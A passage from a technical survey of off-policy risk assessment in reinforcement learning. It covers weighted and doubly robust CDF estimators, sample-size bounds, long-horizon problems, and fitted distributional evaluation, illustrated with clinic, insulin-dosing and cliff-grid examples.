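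With ε = 0.01, the true 5% quantile lies between the estimated 4% and 6% quantiles. Where the true CDF rises steadily, this interval shrinks in proportion to ε. In the example with p = 0.05, the CDF is flat at exactly this level, so the interval almost always runs from 0 to D, however large the log. Huang and colleagues leave open how quickly such intervals shrink in general, but an operator can check whether the estimated CDF is nearly flat around the level of interest. If it is, the quantile estimate is fragile.

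Waudby-Smith and colleagues construct a band that gives such intervals for all quantiles at once. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* checks whether a quantile stays below a fixed limit, which requires only the CDF at that limit.

### How many logs a guarantee takes

For the weighted estimate, Huang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the largest error in the CDF is at most

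ε = √(8 · w_max² · ln(4/δ) / n),

where w_max is the largest weight that any situation and action could produce.

Covering every threshold at once adds little to this bound. With the log sorted by return, records enter F̂ one at a time as t rises, so the proof has to control only n sums. Attaching random plus and minus signs to the terms turns these sums into the positions of a random walk. The probability that the walk ever passes a given level is at most twice the probability that it ends beyond that level, so a bound on the final position is almost enough. UnO, by contrast, has to divide its allowed failure probability among its key points, but it doesn't need a known maximum weight.

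For a margin of error e on a measure with constant L, the bound gives

n = 8 · w_max² · ln(4/δ) · (L/e)².

With outcomes between 0 and 1, a largest weight of 10, 95% confidence and a margin e of 0.05, the factor 8 × 10² × ln(4/0.05) is about 3,506. For the mean, L is 1, so L/e is 20 and the number of logs required is 3,506 × 20², or about 1.4 million. This number grows with the square of L, so the variance (L = 3) requires 9 times as many logs as the mean, and the 5% CVaR (L = 20) requires 400 times as many.

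A second bound, of a type named after the mathematician Sergei Bernstein, also uses w₂, the average squared weight under the behaviour policy:

ε = 4 · w_max · ln(4/δ) / n + 2 · √(2 · w₂ · ln(4/δ) / n).

The largest weight now appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The average squared weight can be 2 even when the largest weight is 10, if large weights are rare. For example, one record in 82 could have a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 0.89.

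| Measure | L | CDF error allowed | Logs needed, using the largest weight | Logs needed, with an average squared weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.05 | 1.4 million | 35,000 |
| Variance | 3 | 0.0167 | 12.6 million | 273,000 |
| 5% CVaR | 20 | 0.0025 | 561 million | 11 million |

A large website could log 11 million visits. No single clinic will log 11 million patients.

These sample sizes are sufficient for the guarantee but can be much larger than necessary, partly because the proof is loose. If the log came from the target policy itself, all weights would be 1, and the first bound would require about 14,000 records for a CDF error of 0.05. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which applies in that case, requires 738.

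The constant for the variance can also be reduced from 3D² to D². If we move from F₁ to F₂ by gradually mixing in more of F₂, the variance changes at a rate of at most ε · (m² + (D − m)²), where m is the mean of the current mixture. This rate never exceeds εD². For D = 1, the variance then needs 1.4 million logs instead of 12.6 million, as many as the mean needs.

For CVaR, multiplying by D/α assumes that the misplaced probability could move across the whole range of outcomes. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) instead computes CVaR on a shifted CDF that lies on one side of the true one if the error bound holds. For low returns, this reduces the margin from εD/α to at most ε/α times the estimated quantile just above level α. If that quantile is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the margin is a fifth as wide, so 22 million logs give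 the same margin that would otherwise require 561 million.

The dependence on α can also be weaker. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a one-sided bound with error of order 1/√(αn), so the required number of outcomes grows with 1/α instead of 1/α². At the 5% level, that is about 20 times fewer outcomes, ignoring constants. The result assumes bounded, independent outcomes observed under the policy itself, so it doesn't cover reweighted logs.

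Finally, the largest weight may be a poor summary of the overlap. For target policies that always choose the same action in a given situation, *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* replaces it with the root mean square of 1/β for the target policy's actions, computed from the log. Suppose that β takes the target policy's action with a probability of 0.1 in 1% of situations and 0.8 in the rest. The largest weight is 10, but the root mean square is only 1.6, and bounding the mean takes about 109,000 records instead of 1.4 million. If β never takes the target policy's action in some situations, the bound adds the share of records from those situations to the possible error.

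OPRA's guarantee also assumes independent records and a sample size fixed in advance. In *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) construct a band for weighted CDFs that doesn't require either assumption or an upper limit on the weights. If conditions change during logging, the band covers the target policy's average CDF over that period, which may differ from its CDF at release.

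### Adding a model of the outcomes

Reweighting uses only records of an action to estimate its outcomes, whereas a model can also predict outcomes for actions that rarely appear in the log. Let M(t; x, a) be the model's predicted probability that action a in situation x has an outcome of at most t. The model could come from a simulator, experts or a regression on the log.

The direct method averages these predictions over the target policy's choices:

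M(t; x, π) = Σ π(a | x) · M(t; x, a), summed over all actions a,

F̂_DM(t) = (1/n) Σ M(t; xᵢ, π), with i running from 1 to n.

The model-based estimate uses only the situations from the log and ignores the logged outcomes, except any used to fit the model. Because the formula has no weights, the estimate varies little from one log to the next. But any error in the model passes directly into the estimate, and if the model is wrong about the new treatment, logging more patients without changing the model doesn't help.

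The doubly robust estimator starts from the same prediction and corrects it with the logged outcomes:

F̂_DR(t) = (1/n) Σ [ M(t; xᵢ, π) + wᵢ · (1{Gᵢ ≤ t} − M(t; xᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

The first term is the model's prediction for the target policy. The bracket after the importance weight wᵢ is the model's error on the logged action, which is the observed outcome (0 or 1) minus the predicted one.

The clinic from the first section shows how the correction works. Records of the old treatment have a weight of 0.5 and records of the new one a weight of 3, and the bad outcome, a return of −28, has a true frequency of 3% under the target policy. Suppose a model predicts it for 10% of patients on the new treatment, twice the true rate. Since the target policy gives that treatment 60% of the time, the direct method estimates the frequency at 0.6 × 0.10 = 6%. For a typical log of 100 patients, the doubly robust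 terms at t = −28 are:

| Records | Prediction for π | Correction | Total per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 old treatment, return 10 | 0.06 | 0.5 × (0 − 0) = 0 | 0.06 |
| 19 new treatment, return 12 | 0.06 | 3 × (0 − 0.10) = −0.30 | −0.24 |
| 1 new treatment, return −28 | 0.06 | 3 × (1 − 0.10) = 2.70 | 2.76 |

The 100 totals average 0.03, which is correct. With recorded propensities, the estimator is unbiased even if the model is wrong.

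A good model reduces the variance more at some points on the curve than at others. Huang and colleagues split the variance into three parts: randomness in the outcomes, differences between situations, and randomness in β's choice of actions. A model can reduce only the last part. In the clinic, a perfect model cuts the variance contributed by each record at t = 12 from 1 to 0, because the weighted estimate there is wrong only when the weights don't add up to n. At t = −28, it cuts the variance only from 0.089 to 0.086, or about 4%, because chance still determines whether the few patients on the new treatment have the bad outcome. The model therefore gives little help to an operator who worries about rare random harms.

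The estimator is called "doubly robust" because, when the log doesn't record propensities and the operator has to estimate them, it still converges to the truth as the log grows if either the estimated propensities or the model does. The remaining bias is the average product of the two errors. If the relative error in the propensities is 10% everywhere and the model is off by 0.05 everywhere, the bias is 0.005. The guaranteed bound loosens much faster. Huang and colleagues add a term equal to the largest propensity error, multiplied by the largest weight, w_max, and divided by the smallest estimated propensity. If w_max is 10 and the smallest estimated propensity is 0.1, a propensity error of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound on the CDF error.

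#### Repairing an invalid curve

The doubly robust estimate can leave the range from 0 to 1, and it can also fall as t rises. Suppose the clinic's log happens to include 25 patients on the new treatment, none of whom has the bad outcome. The estimate is zero for t below −28. At t = −28, the 75 old-treatment records contribute 0.06 each and the 25 new-treatment records contribute −0.24 each, so the average drops to −0.015, a negative probability. This happens because the model predicted bad outcomes that didn't occur, and the correction subtracted too much for them.

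Huang and colleagues repair the curve by replacing its value at t with the highest value it has reached at or below t, then clipping it to between 0 and 1. This doesn't increase the largest error. The true CDF never falls, so an estimate that was at most ε too high at some lower threshold is also at most ε too high at t. In the example, the repaired estimate at −28 is zero, so the curve is valid but omits the bad outcome. Replacing a dip with an earlier peak also shifts probability toward lower outcomes, which is cautious for returns and optimistic for costs. Isotonic regression, which fits the closest curve that never falls, is an alternative, but which repair is best is still an open question.

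The guarantee for the doubly robust estimator is weaker than the one for plain weighting, even though its estimates usually vary less. Under the same conditions as before, the bound of Huang and colleagues requires about 40 million logs for the mean, compared with 1.4 million for plain weighting. Their bound does not depend on how accurate the model is, and they describe finding a tighter one as an open problem. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* narrows the gap, with a doubly robust bound less than twice as wide as its bound for plain weighting when there is full overlap. This bound still has to allow for a badly wrong model, which can make the doubly robust estimator do worse than plain weighting.

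### Tests with page blocks and handwritten digits

Nobody knows the target policy's true CDF in real logs, so Huang and colleagues built logs from classification datasets, in which every example has a known correct label. The example's features become the situation, and the possible labels become the actions. The target policy chooses labels with the probabilities that a trained logistic regression classifier assigns. The behaviour policy follows the target policy a tenth of the time and otherwise picks a label uniformly at random.

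For each example, the behaviour policy draws one label and receives a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The log contains only this label and its reward, so a wrong guess doesn't reveal the correct label. The researchers know all the correct labels, however, so they can calculate the target policy's true performance.

PageBlocks contains 5,472 parts of document pages, such as text and pictures, with five possible labels. OptDigits contains 5,620 handwritten digits, with ten possible labels. Because of the random labels, no weight can exceed 3.6 in PageBlocks or 5.3 in OptDigits. The researchers split each log in two, trained the model on one half and applied it to the other. They then swapped the halves and averaged the two estimates, so that they never corrected a model with the records used to train it.

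Over 500 runs on PageBlocks, the doubly robust estimator had the lowest CDF error at every sample size. It needed about a tenth as much data as the weighted and self-normalised estimators to reach the same error. The model was fairly accurate here, and the direct method also did well, although its results varied widely with small samples.

On OptDigits, when data were scarce, the model was poor and the doubly robust estimator did worse than both weighting methods. With more than about 1,000 records, the model improved and the doubly robust estimator did better than both. The direct method had a competitive CDF error but relatively large errors in the risk measures, so a small error in part of the CDF can still cause a large error in a particular risk measure.

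The gain was smaller for the mean than for the CDF. The following mean squared errors are for the estimated mean return on PageBlocks, over 1,000 repetitions:

| Records | Average of weighted returns | OPRA with weighting | OPRA, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0075 | 0.0044 | 0.0016 |
| 924 | 0.00075 | 0.00047 | 0.00023 |
| 5,472 | 0.000125 | 0.000071 | 0.000034 |

With all 5,472 records, the doubly robust estimator had about half the squared error of OPRA with weighting, so it would need about half as much data for the same accuracy. An older doubly robust method that estimates only the mean had the same errors, so estimating the whole curve did not reduce accuracy. For the variance, OPRA with weighting had about a sixth of the squared error of the split-log estimator by Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, and adding a model made almost no difference.

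The table also shows that the guarantees are loose. With all the records, OPRA with weighting typically missed the true mean by about 0.008, while the first bound would have allowed an error of 0.08 even if every weight had been 1.

The two datasets are a limited test of distribution estimation because the reward can only be 0 or 1, so the whole CDF depends on one unknown number, the probability of a wrong label. Any policy that is wrong at least 5% of the time has a 5% CVaR of zero. The variance is the probability of a correct label times the probability of a wrong one, so it hardly changes when the two are nearly equal, as they were in OptDigits, where the variance was close to its maximum of 0.25.

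The tests also favoured the doubly robust estimator, which uses a model to reduce variance. The situation and the label completely determine the reward, so none of the variance comes from randomness in the outcomes, which a model can't reduce. The reduction in variance would be smaller in medicine, where a patient can react badly to a treatment for reasons that no record contains.

Huang and colleagues also tested a task with more than two possible rewards, using the diabetes simulator from the previous section. The target policy was the simulator's built-in controller, and the reward depended on how much of the day the patient's glucose stayed within acceptable limits. Over 100 repetitions, the doubly robust estimator had lower errors than the other three methods for the CDF, the mean and the 5% CVaR. This supports using it for the estimate itself when an operator has a reasonable model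 and recorded propensities, even though plain weighting currently has the tighter guarantee.

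## Long episodes: 200 steps on a cliff grid and in insulin dosing

In UnO's diabetes task, the policy effectively made one decision a day. Many policies make hundreds of decisions in an episode, and the importance weight is then a product of hundreds of ratios. In *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) extend OPRA to such episodes and test it on two tasks with up to 200 steps.

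Suppose that every step offers two actions. The behaviour policy picks each half the time, and the target policy picks them 61.18% and 38.82% of the time. The squared weight of a single step then averages 1.05. If the steps are independent, the averages multiply, so the squared weight of a 200-step episode averages 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,300. The effective sample size is the number of episodes divided by this figure, so 100,000 logged episodes carry about as much information as six episodes from the target policy.

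This problem may look milder in the log than it is. Most of the 17,300 comes from episodes with weights above a million, which are so rare that a log of 100,000 episodes almost never contains one. The effective sample size computed from such a log is usually around a hundred, and the weights usually add up to less than they should. If one of these episodes does appear, it dominates the estimate.

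The average squared weight stays below 3 over 200 steps only if the target policy picks the first action no more than about 53.7% of the time. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, also conclude that weighting whole episodes works only for target policies very close to the behaviour policy, because the error bound grows exponentially with the number of steps.

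They also describe a case where this failure seems absurd, with only one situation and two actions. The behaviour policy picks between the actions at random, while the target policy always takes the first. The chance that a 200-step logged episode contains only the first action is 1 in 2²⁰⁰, so every logged episode gets a weight of zero. Yet 1,000 episodes contain about 100,000 records of that action, which is plenty to learn what it does. Weighting whole episodes makes no use of the fact that the situation repeats.

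### Why the remedies for the mean don't carry over

The mean return is the sum of the mean rewards of all steps, and each reward depends only on the decisions made up to that step. Per-decision importance sampling therefore multiplies each reward by the ratios up to its own step and drops the later ones. This helps with early rewards, but the weights of late rewards are still long products.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), which gave the problem its name, replaces the product with a single ratio, which is how often the target policy visits a given state and takes a given action, divided by how often the behaviour policy does. A state is a description of the situation such that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action (the Markov assumption). *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019)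 estimates the target policy's distribution over states at every step and proves an error bound that grows only polynomially with episode length.

These visitation weights still need overlap, meaning the behaviour policy has to reach every state and action that the target policy uses (*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, 2026).

The CDF is harder to estimate, because whether a return is at most t depends on all the rewards of an episode together. Suppose each of two steps gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the two rewards are independent, the return is 0 in a quarter of episodes. If the second reward always equals the first, the return is 0 in half of them, and if it always differs from the first, the return is never 0. The mean return is 1 and the reward frequencies at each step are the same in all three cases, so no method that uses only these frequencies can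 distinguish the three policies.

There is one useful exception. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, show that CVaR depends only on the mean when most episodes reach the highest possible return, x*, and the probability of falling short of it is below α. The worst fraction α then contains every failure plus some perfect episodes, so

CVaR(α) = (mean − (1 − α) · x*) / α.

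For policy B from the first section, which returns 12 in 95% of episodes and −28 in the rest, this gives (10 − 0.9 × 12) / 0.1 = −8, the correct 10% CVaR. An operator could estimate the mean with visitation weights and convert it to CVaR this way, although dividing by α multiplies the error in the mean by 1/α. The formula suits tasks that either succeed completely or fail, but not insulin dosing, where almost every day goes slightly differently.

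### Adding the reward so far to the state

A more general approach is to include the running total of rewards in the state. The return is then the running total at the last step, so F(t) depends only on which states the policy reaches at the end. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls the added quantity a "stock". *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) updates it by adding the latest reward and dividing by the discount factor γ, which keeps the enlarged state Markov.

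Both papers use the larger state to search for good policies, not to reweight logs. In principle, visitation weights on the larger state would give the CDF, but overlap would then have to hold for every combination of situation and running total. A grid of 48 cells with 500 possible totals has 24,000 combinations, and a log that covers every cell well may contain few visits to a particular cell with a particular total. *Reward Redistribution* describes another problem, which is that the CVaR objective gives a learning algorithm very sparse feedback. Huang and colleagues left open whether visitation weights can be made to work for the CDF.

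Operators with a simulator that can start from any state have an easier option. Bourigault and colleagues sample individual steps instead of complete episodes, concentrating on the steps whose uncertainty most affects CVaR. On a slippery cliff grid with 20-step episodes, this reduced the squared error of the 10% CVaR estimate by 76% compared with sampling complete episodes for the same amount of simulation.

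They also measured how much it helps to pool data from different steps. In one test, a language model answers a question and then repeatedly reviews its own answer, and the same review prompt can come up at several steps. Fitting each step separately was as accurate as pooling with two calls to the model, but had 4 to 10 times the squared error with four or six calls. An operator who has only a log can't do any of this, because it requires sampling what happens next from states the operator chooses.

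### A recursion for the CDF

With a log alone, Huang and colleagues break the CDF down step by step. Let F_s(t) be the probability that the target policy collects at most t from state s onwards. If the next reward is R, the rest of the episode must bring in no more than (t − R)/γ, so

F_s(t) = E[ w · F_s′((t − R)/γ) ],

where s′ is the next state, w is the weight of the action taken in s, and the average is over what happens under the behaviour policy. After the last step there is nothing left to collect, so F is 1 if the remaining threshold is zero or more and 0 otherwise.

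Without a model, applying this recursion to the logged episodes multiplies the weights together and produces exactly UnO's estimate, so accuracy doesn't improve. But the recursion makes it possible to insert a prediction at every step.

The model-based estimator, or direct method, first estimates the probabilities of rewards and next states from the log, for instance by counting. It then works backwards from the last step to calculate F̄_{s,a}(t), the predicted CDF after taking action a in state s. Averaging this over the target policy's actions gives F̄_s(t), and averaging F̄_s(t) over the starting states in the log gives the final estimate. Neural networks can replace counting when there are too many states. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* reports that learning the full distribution this way takes no more data than conventional methods need for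 the mean.

This method has no weights, so nothing in it grows exponentially just because the policies differ. In Jiang and Xie's example with one situation, it would give an accurate answer from a modest log. As in one-step problems, its weakness is bias, which can be large if the log covers some states poorly or the state leaves out something that matters.

An analyst can always satisfy the Markov assumption by treating the entire recorded history as the state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) does this for a programme of home visits to families. But in long episodes hardly any history occurs more than once, so there is little data to pool across episodes.

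### The doubly robust recursion, traced through two steps

The multi-step doubly robust estimator corrects the model at every step, in the same way that the one-step version corrects it once:

F̂_s(t) = F̄_s(t) + w · [ F̂_s′((t − r)/γ) − F̄_{s,a}(t) ].

The bracket compares what the logged episode went on to do with what the model predicted for the logged action.

In this example, a patient gets one insulin dose in the morning and one in the evening. Each half-day brings a reward of 1 if glucose stays in range and −2 if it falls too low, and γ is 1. The behaviour policy gives high and low doses equally often, and the target policy gives a high dose 80% of the time. A high dose therefore has a weight of 1.6 and a low dose 0.4. The model predicts that glucose falls too low after 20% of high doses and 5% of low ones.

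The operator wants F(−1), the probability that glucose falls too low at least once in a day. Under the target policy, the model predicts low glucose in 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 17% of half-days, and so in 1 − 0.83² = 31.1% of days. If the morning dose is high, the prediction for the day is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.17 = 33.6%.

In the logged episode, both doses were high. The morning went well and the evening did not. The calculation starts at the end:

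| | Remaining threshold | Model, target policy | Model, logged dose | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the evening | 0 | – | – | 1 |
| Evening | −2 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 + 1.6 × (1 − 0.20) = 1.45 |
| Morning | −1 | 0.311 | 0.336 | 0.311 + 1.6 × (1.45 − 0.336) = 2.09 |

Plain reweighting would count this episode as 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56. If the evening had gone well too, reweighting would count the episode as 0 and the doubly robust estimator would count it as −0.47. Both methods are unbiased whether or not the model is right. If the model is right, the doubly robust estimator reduces the variance per episode from 0.54 to 0.37.

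As in the one-step case, the resulting curve can decrease or leave the range from 0 to 1, and Huang and colleagues repair it in the same way. They also test a version that divides the weights at each step by their sum. *Quantile Off-Policy Evaluation via Deep Conditional Generative Learning* (2022) constructs another doubly robust estimator for sequences of decisions. It estimates quantiles directly, then combines them into an estimate of the mean that is less sensitive to extreme rewards.

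### Counting the returns above the threshold

Instead of adding up the weights of episodes with a return of at most t, an operator can add up the weights of those above t and subtract the result from 1:

F̂_comp(t) = 1 − (1/n) Σ ρᵢ · 1{Gᵢ > t}.

With equal weights, this complementary estimator would match F̂. With importance weights, the two curves differ by a constant. If the average weight in the log is 0.9, the complementary curve is 0.1 higher. F̂ then ends at 0.9, which puts the missing 10% of probability above every logged return. The complementary curve starts at 0.1, which puts that 10% below every logged return.

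The two estimators are accurate at opposite ends. The variance of F̂(t) comes from the squared weights of the episodes at or below t, and there are few of those in the lower tail. The variance of the complementary estimator comes from the episodes above t, and there are few of those in the upper tail. For the patient with two doses, the variances per episode are:

| Threshold t | True F(t) | Counting returns at or below t | Counting returns above t | Doubly robust, correct model |
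|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

F̂ is the better choice for the worst tail when outcomes are rewards, because that tail is the lower one. When outcomes are costs, the worst tail is the upper one, and the complementary estimator is better. In one passage, Huang and colleagues recommend the complementary estimator for the lower tail of rewards, but this conflicts with their variance formulas and their results on the cliff grid.

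In long episodes, the better estimator for the worst tail will usually make the policy look somewhat safer than it is, although it is correct on average. It adds up the weights of the bad episodes, and a typical log lacks the rare episodes with the largest weights.

The combined estimator calculates both curves and, at each threshold, uses the one with the lower sample variance. This is useful for measures such as the mean that depend on both tails. Because the two curves differ by a constant, the combined curve jumps wherever it switches between them. With an average weight of 0.9, it places the missing 10% at the switching point, in the middle of the distribution, where it causes less error than at either end. With an average weight above 1, the curve drops there and has to be corrected. The sample variances can also be misleading, since they come from the same log that lacks the rarest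 episodes.

### Limits on any estimator

Could a cleverer method get more from the same log? Huang and colleagues prove that, once the log is large enough, no estimator can guarantee an expected CDF error smaller than

c · √(E[ρ²] / n)

in every environment, where the error is the largest gap between the curves, E[ρ²] is the average squared episode weight and c is a constant. Plain reweighting matches this rate, apart from the constant. So nobody will find a method that improves on the rate of reweighting in all environments.

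Some environments allow much better results, however. The proof treats every possible episode as a separate action with its own unrelated outcome, but if states recur, one episode can be informative about many others. Jiang and Xie's example is easy despite having an enormous E[ρ²].

"Large enough" is also a demanding condition. The log must contain at least a constant times ρ_max²/E[ρ²] episodes, where ρ_max is the largest possible episode weight. In the example with the 61.18% and 38.82% choices, ρ_max is above 10¹⁷, so the log would need something like 10³⁰ episodes. For smaller logs, an intermediate result in the proof adds another source of error, the target policy's probability of producing episodes whose weights are too large for the log to represent.

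For CVaR, the corresponding limit is

c · (D/α) · √(E[ρ²] / n),

where D is the range of outcomes. With α = 1 this is the limit for the mean. It would rule out estimating the 5% CVaR as accurately as the mean in every environment. The factor 1/α can't be right in every case, though. If the two policies are identical, all the weights are 1, and the error of order 1/√(αn) from the previous section is smaller when α is small. The full factor can apply when the bad outcomes occur in the very episodes that have the largest weights.

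The third limit is a Cramér–Rao bound, which gives the lowest variance that any unbiased estimator of F(t) can have. Per episode, it is

Σ E[ ρ_{h−1}² · V_h ], summed over the steps h,

where ρ_{h−1} is the product of the weights before step h. V_h is the variance that the environment's own randomness at that step adds to the probability of ending at or below t. The doubly robust estimator reaches this bound if its model is perfect. A perfect model therefore removes the noise that comes from the behaviour policy's choice of actions, but no unbiased method can remove the noise from the environment. Since the earlier weights multiply that noise, the variance can still grow exponentially if chance plays a part late in the episode. The direct method escapes the bound because it is biased.

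The bound holds for environments in which each state can occur at only one step and the reward so far identifies the whole history. An earlier, more general line of the proof replaces the squared product of weights with a ratio based on how often each policy reaches a given state with a given reward so far. If many histories lead to the same state and total, this ratio is much less extreme than the weights of individual histories. In the two-dose example, using the ratio gives a variance of 0.31, compared with 0.37 for the doubly robust estimator with a perfect model. The difference is how much a method could improve by including the running total in its state.

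### Tests on the cliff grid and in the diabetes simulator

Cliffwalk is a 4 by 12 grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and must reach the lower right, and the cells between them are a cliff. The penalty is 1 for each step and 100 for stepping into the cliff. Huang and colleagues made the grid slippery, with a 5% chance at every step of moving towards the cliff. The shortest route passes ten cells along the edge, so an agent taking it has about a 40% chance of falling at least once. A standard learning algorithm, Q-learning, produced the target policy.

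The diabetes task uses the simulator from the UnO tests, but with up to 200 dosing decisions per episode. The policy takes the patient's glucose and the carbohydrates in the last meal as input, and picks one of six insulin doses. The reward is 1 if glucose is in range, −1 if above 180 and −2 if below 70. The target policy is again the simulator's built-in controller.

In both tasks, the behaviour policy followed the target policy with probability λ and otherwise picked an action uniformly at random. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests for several values of λ. They built the models by counting, after dividing the continuous diabetes states into groups. For the cliff grid, they deliberately gave the model an episode length of 201 steps instead of 200. As in the one-step tests, they never corrected a model with the records used to build it. The results are averages over 1,000 repetitions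 on the cliff grid and 100 in the diabetes simulator.

In both tasks, the two doubly robust estimators had lower errors than every method based on weights alone for the CDF, the mean and the CVaR of the worst 25% of outcomes. With very small logs, the direct method sometimes did best, because a rough model is better than a correction based on a handful of usable episodes.

Outcomes on the cliff grid are costs, so the worst tail is the upper one. The complementary estimator was far more accurate than F̂ for both the worst-tail CVaR and the mean, while F̂ was more accurate for the average of the best outcomes. F̂ was less accurate for the mean because any probability missing from it counts at the highest possible cost, in theory 20,000, which is far above the cost of an ordinary walk. The combined estimator was never worse than either of the two, and with larger logs it was sometimes better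 than both.

The direct method predicted low costs well but high costs poorly, so its errors were small for the best tail but not for the worst. An operator who checked its model only against ordinary episodes would have found it accurate and missed its errors on falls from the cliff. The doubly robust estimators did well in both tails.

The mean again lost little accuracy when it was computed from the estimated CDF instead of directly. With plain weighting and with the doubly robust method, it was at least as accurate as the direct estimate. With normalised weights, the direct estimate could be more accurate in small logs, but the difference disappeared as the logs grew.

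As with one-step decisions, these results support using the doubly robust estimator for estimates but not for guarantees. Its proven error bound includes the largest one-step weight raised to the number of steps. Even if that weight were only 1.1, this factor would be about 190 million after 200 steps, so no realistic logged dataset would give a useful bound.

The tests were also easier than many real problems. The behaviour policy was again a mixture that included the target policy. The shortest route across the grid takes 13 steps, so many episodes may have involved far fewer than 200 decisions. Accuracy on the worst 25% of outcomes, a broad tail, is little evidence of accuracy on the worst 5% or 0.1%.

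Real patients may also violate the Markov assumption on which the models depend. Shi reports two statistical tests of this assumption on hourly data from the six diabetes patients in the first section. Both rejected it when the state covered only the latest one, two or three hours, but not when it covered four or more. A model that uses only current glucose and the last meal would therefore probably be wrong for these patients. The doubly robust estimator would still be unbiased if the log contained the propensities, but it would have to rely on its weights to correct the model. Chandak and colleagues warn that the exponential growth of these weights may be unavoidable without the Markov assumption.

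## Learning the return distribution instead of reweighting: fitted and quantile-regression evaluators

An operator who accepts the Markov assumption can estimate the return distribution without weighting episodes. The direct method in the previous section does this with a model of the environment. Other evaluators learn the distribution without such a model, by regression on single logged transitions.

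### The distributional Bellman equation

Let Z(s, a) be the random return after action a in state s if the target policy makes every later decision. The distributional Bellman equation relates it to the return one step later:

Z(s, a) ~ R + γ · Z(S′, A′),

where R is the reward, S′ the next state and A′ the action that π picks there. The sign ~ means that the two sides have the same distribution, although they need not be equal in any particular episode. Mohammadi, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation*, trace the equation to work by Rösler in 1992 and by Bellemare and others in 2017.

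The CDF recursion in the previous section needed a weight because β had chosen the action. Here the action is given, so no weight is needed. A record of what followed a high insulin dose is equally informative whichever policy chose the dose. The evaluator draws the next action, A′, from π instead of taking it from the log.

This also removes the need for propensities, but the state has to include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If doctors gave high doses to patients who looked ill, and the log doesn't record how patients looked, high doses will seem more harmful than they are. Mohammadi and colleagues list this condition, called sequential exchangeability, alongside the Markov property and overlap.

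The equation becomes an estimator through repeated regression:

1. Start with any guess for the return distribution of every state and action.
2. For each logged transition, take the current guess for the next state under π, multiply the returns by γ and add the logged reward. This is the target for that transition.
3. Fit a new guess to all the targets.
4. Go back to step 2, using the new guess.

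Each record covers only one step, so the procedure can join a step from one patient's episode to a step from another's. It can therefore describe 200-step sequences that no logged episode contains.

For the mean alone, this is fitted Q-evaluation, a long-established method. Wu, Uehara and Sun (2023) extended it to whole distributions with fitted likelihood estimation (FLE), which fits each new guess by maximum likelihood. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generalises the idea to a family of methods called fitted distributional evaluation (FDE) and identifies which loss functions suit step 3.

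### Losses that erase bad outcomes

Suppose a dose has an immediate reward of 0 and γ is 1. It leaves 90% of patients stable, with a return of exactly 10 from then on, and 10% unstable, with a return of exactly −10. The dose's correct return distribution is therefore 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. But each logged transition leads to only one next state, so each target is a single value, and the regression has to combine the targets from different transitions.

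The Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions is the average gap between their quantiles, and total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The Cramér loss is the squared gap between the two CDFs, added up over all thresholds. Minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence leads to maximum likelihood estimation. The table shows the average loss over all transitions for the correct distribution and for a forecast that the return is always 10.

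| Loss | Correct distribution | Always 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Total variation | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Cramér | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| KL | 0.33 | infinite |

An evaluator trained with Wasserstein-1 or total variation as the loss would leave the bad outcomes out of its estimate, however much data it had. The Cramér loss and KL avoid this because the correct distribution minimizes the expected loss. Hong and colleagues prove the same for functional Bregman divergences, a broad family of losses that also includes the energy distance and the squared difference between densities.

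A second requirement is that each round of the iteration brings the guess closer to the truth. Suppose one guess for the next state is that the return is always 0, and another is that it is always 1. The Wasserstein-1 distance between them is 1. Multiplying both returns by γ and adding the reward reduces the distance to γ, and repeated rounds shrink it towards zero. The total variation distance also starts at 1, but it stays there after any number of rounds. Total variation therefore fails both requirements, while Wasserstein-1 works well for measuring the error but poorly as a training loss.

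Finally, a small excess loss has to imply a small error in the distribution. For a loss based on a Gaussian kernel, Hong and colleagues obtain a bound with a remainder that doesn't disappear as the log grows, so they can't guarantee convergence.

### What the error bound depends on

Suppose each round of fitting adds an error of at most ε and shrinks all earlier errors by a factor ζ. After many rounds, the total error is at most

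ε · (1 + ζ + ζ² + …) = ε / (1 − ζ).

For the Wasserstein-1 distance, averaged over the states that π visits, ζ is √γ. With γ = 0.99, the errors from individual rounds can add up to 200 times ε, and it takes more than 900 rounds to reduce the initial guess's error to 1% of its original size. Both numbers are large, but the error doesn't grow exponentially with episode length, as the variance of reweighting can.

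The size of ε depends on the log. With a finite number of states and actions, the bound for the Cramér loss is roughly proportional to

1 / (p_min · √N),

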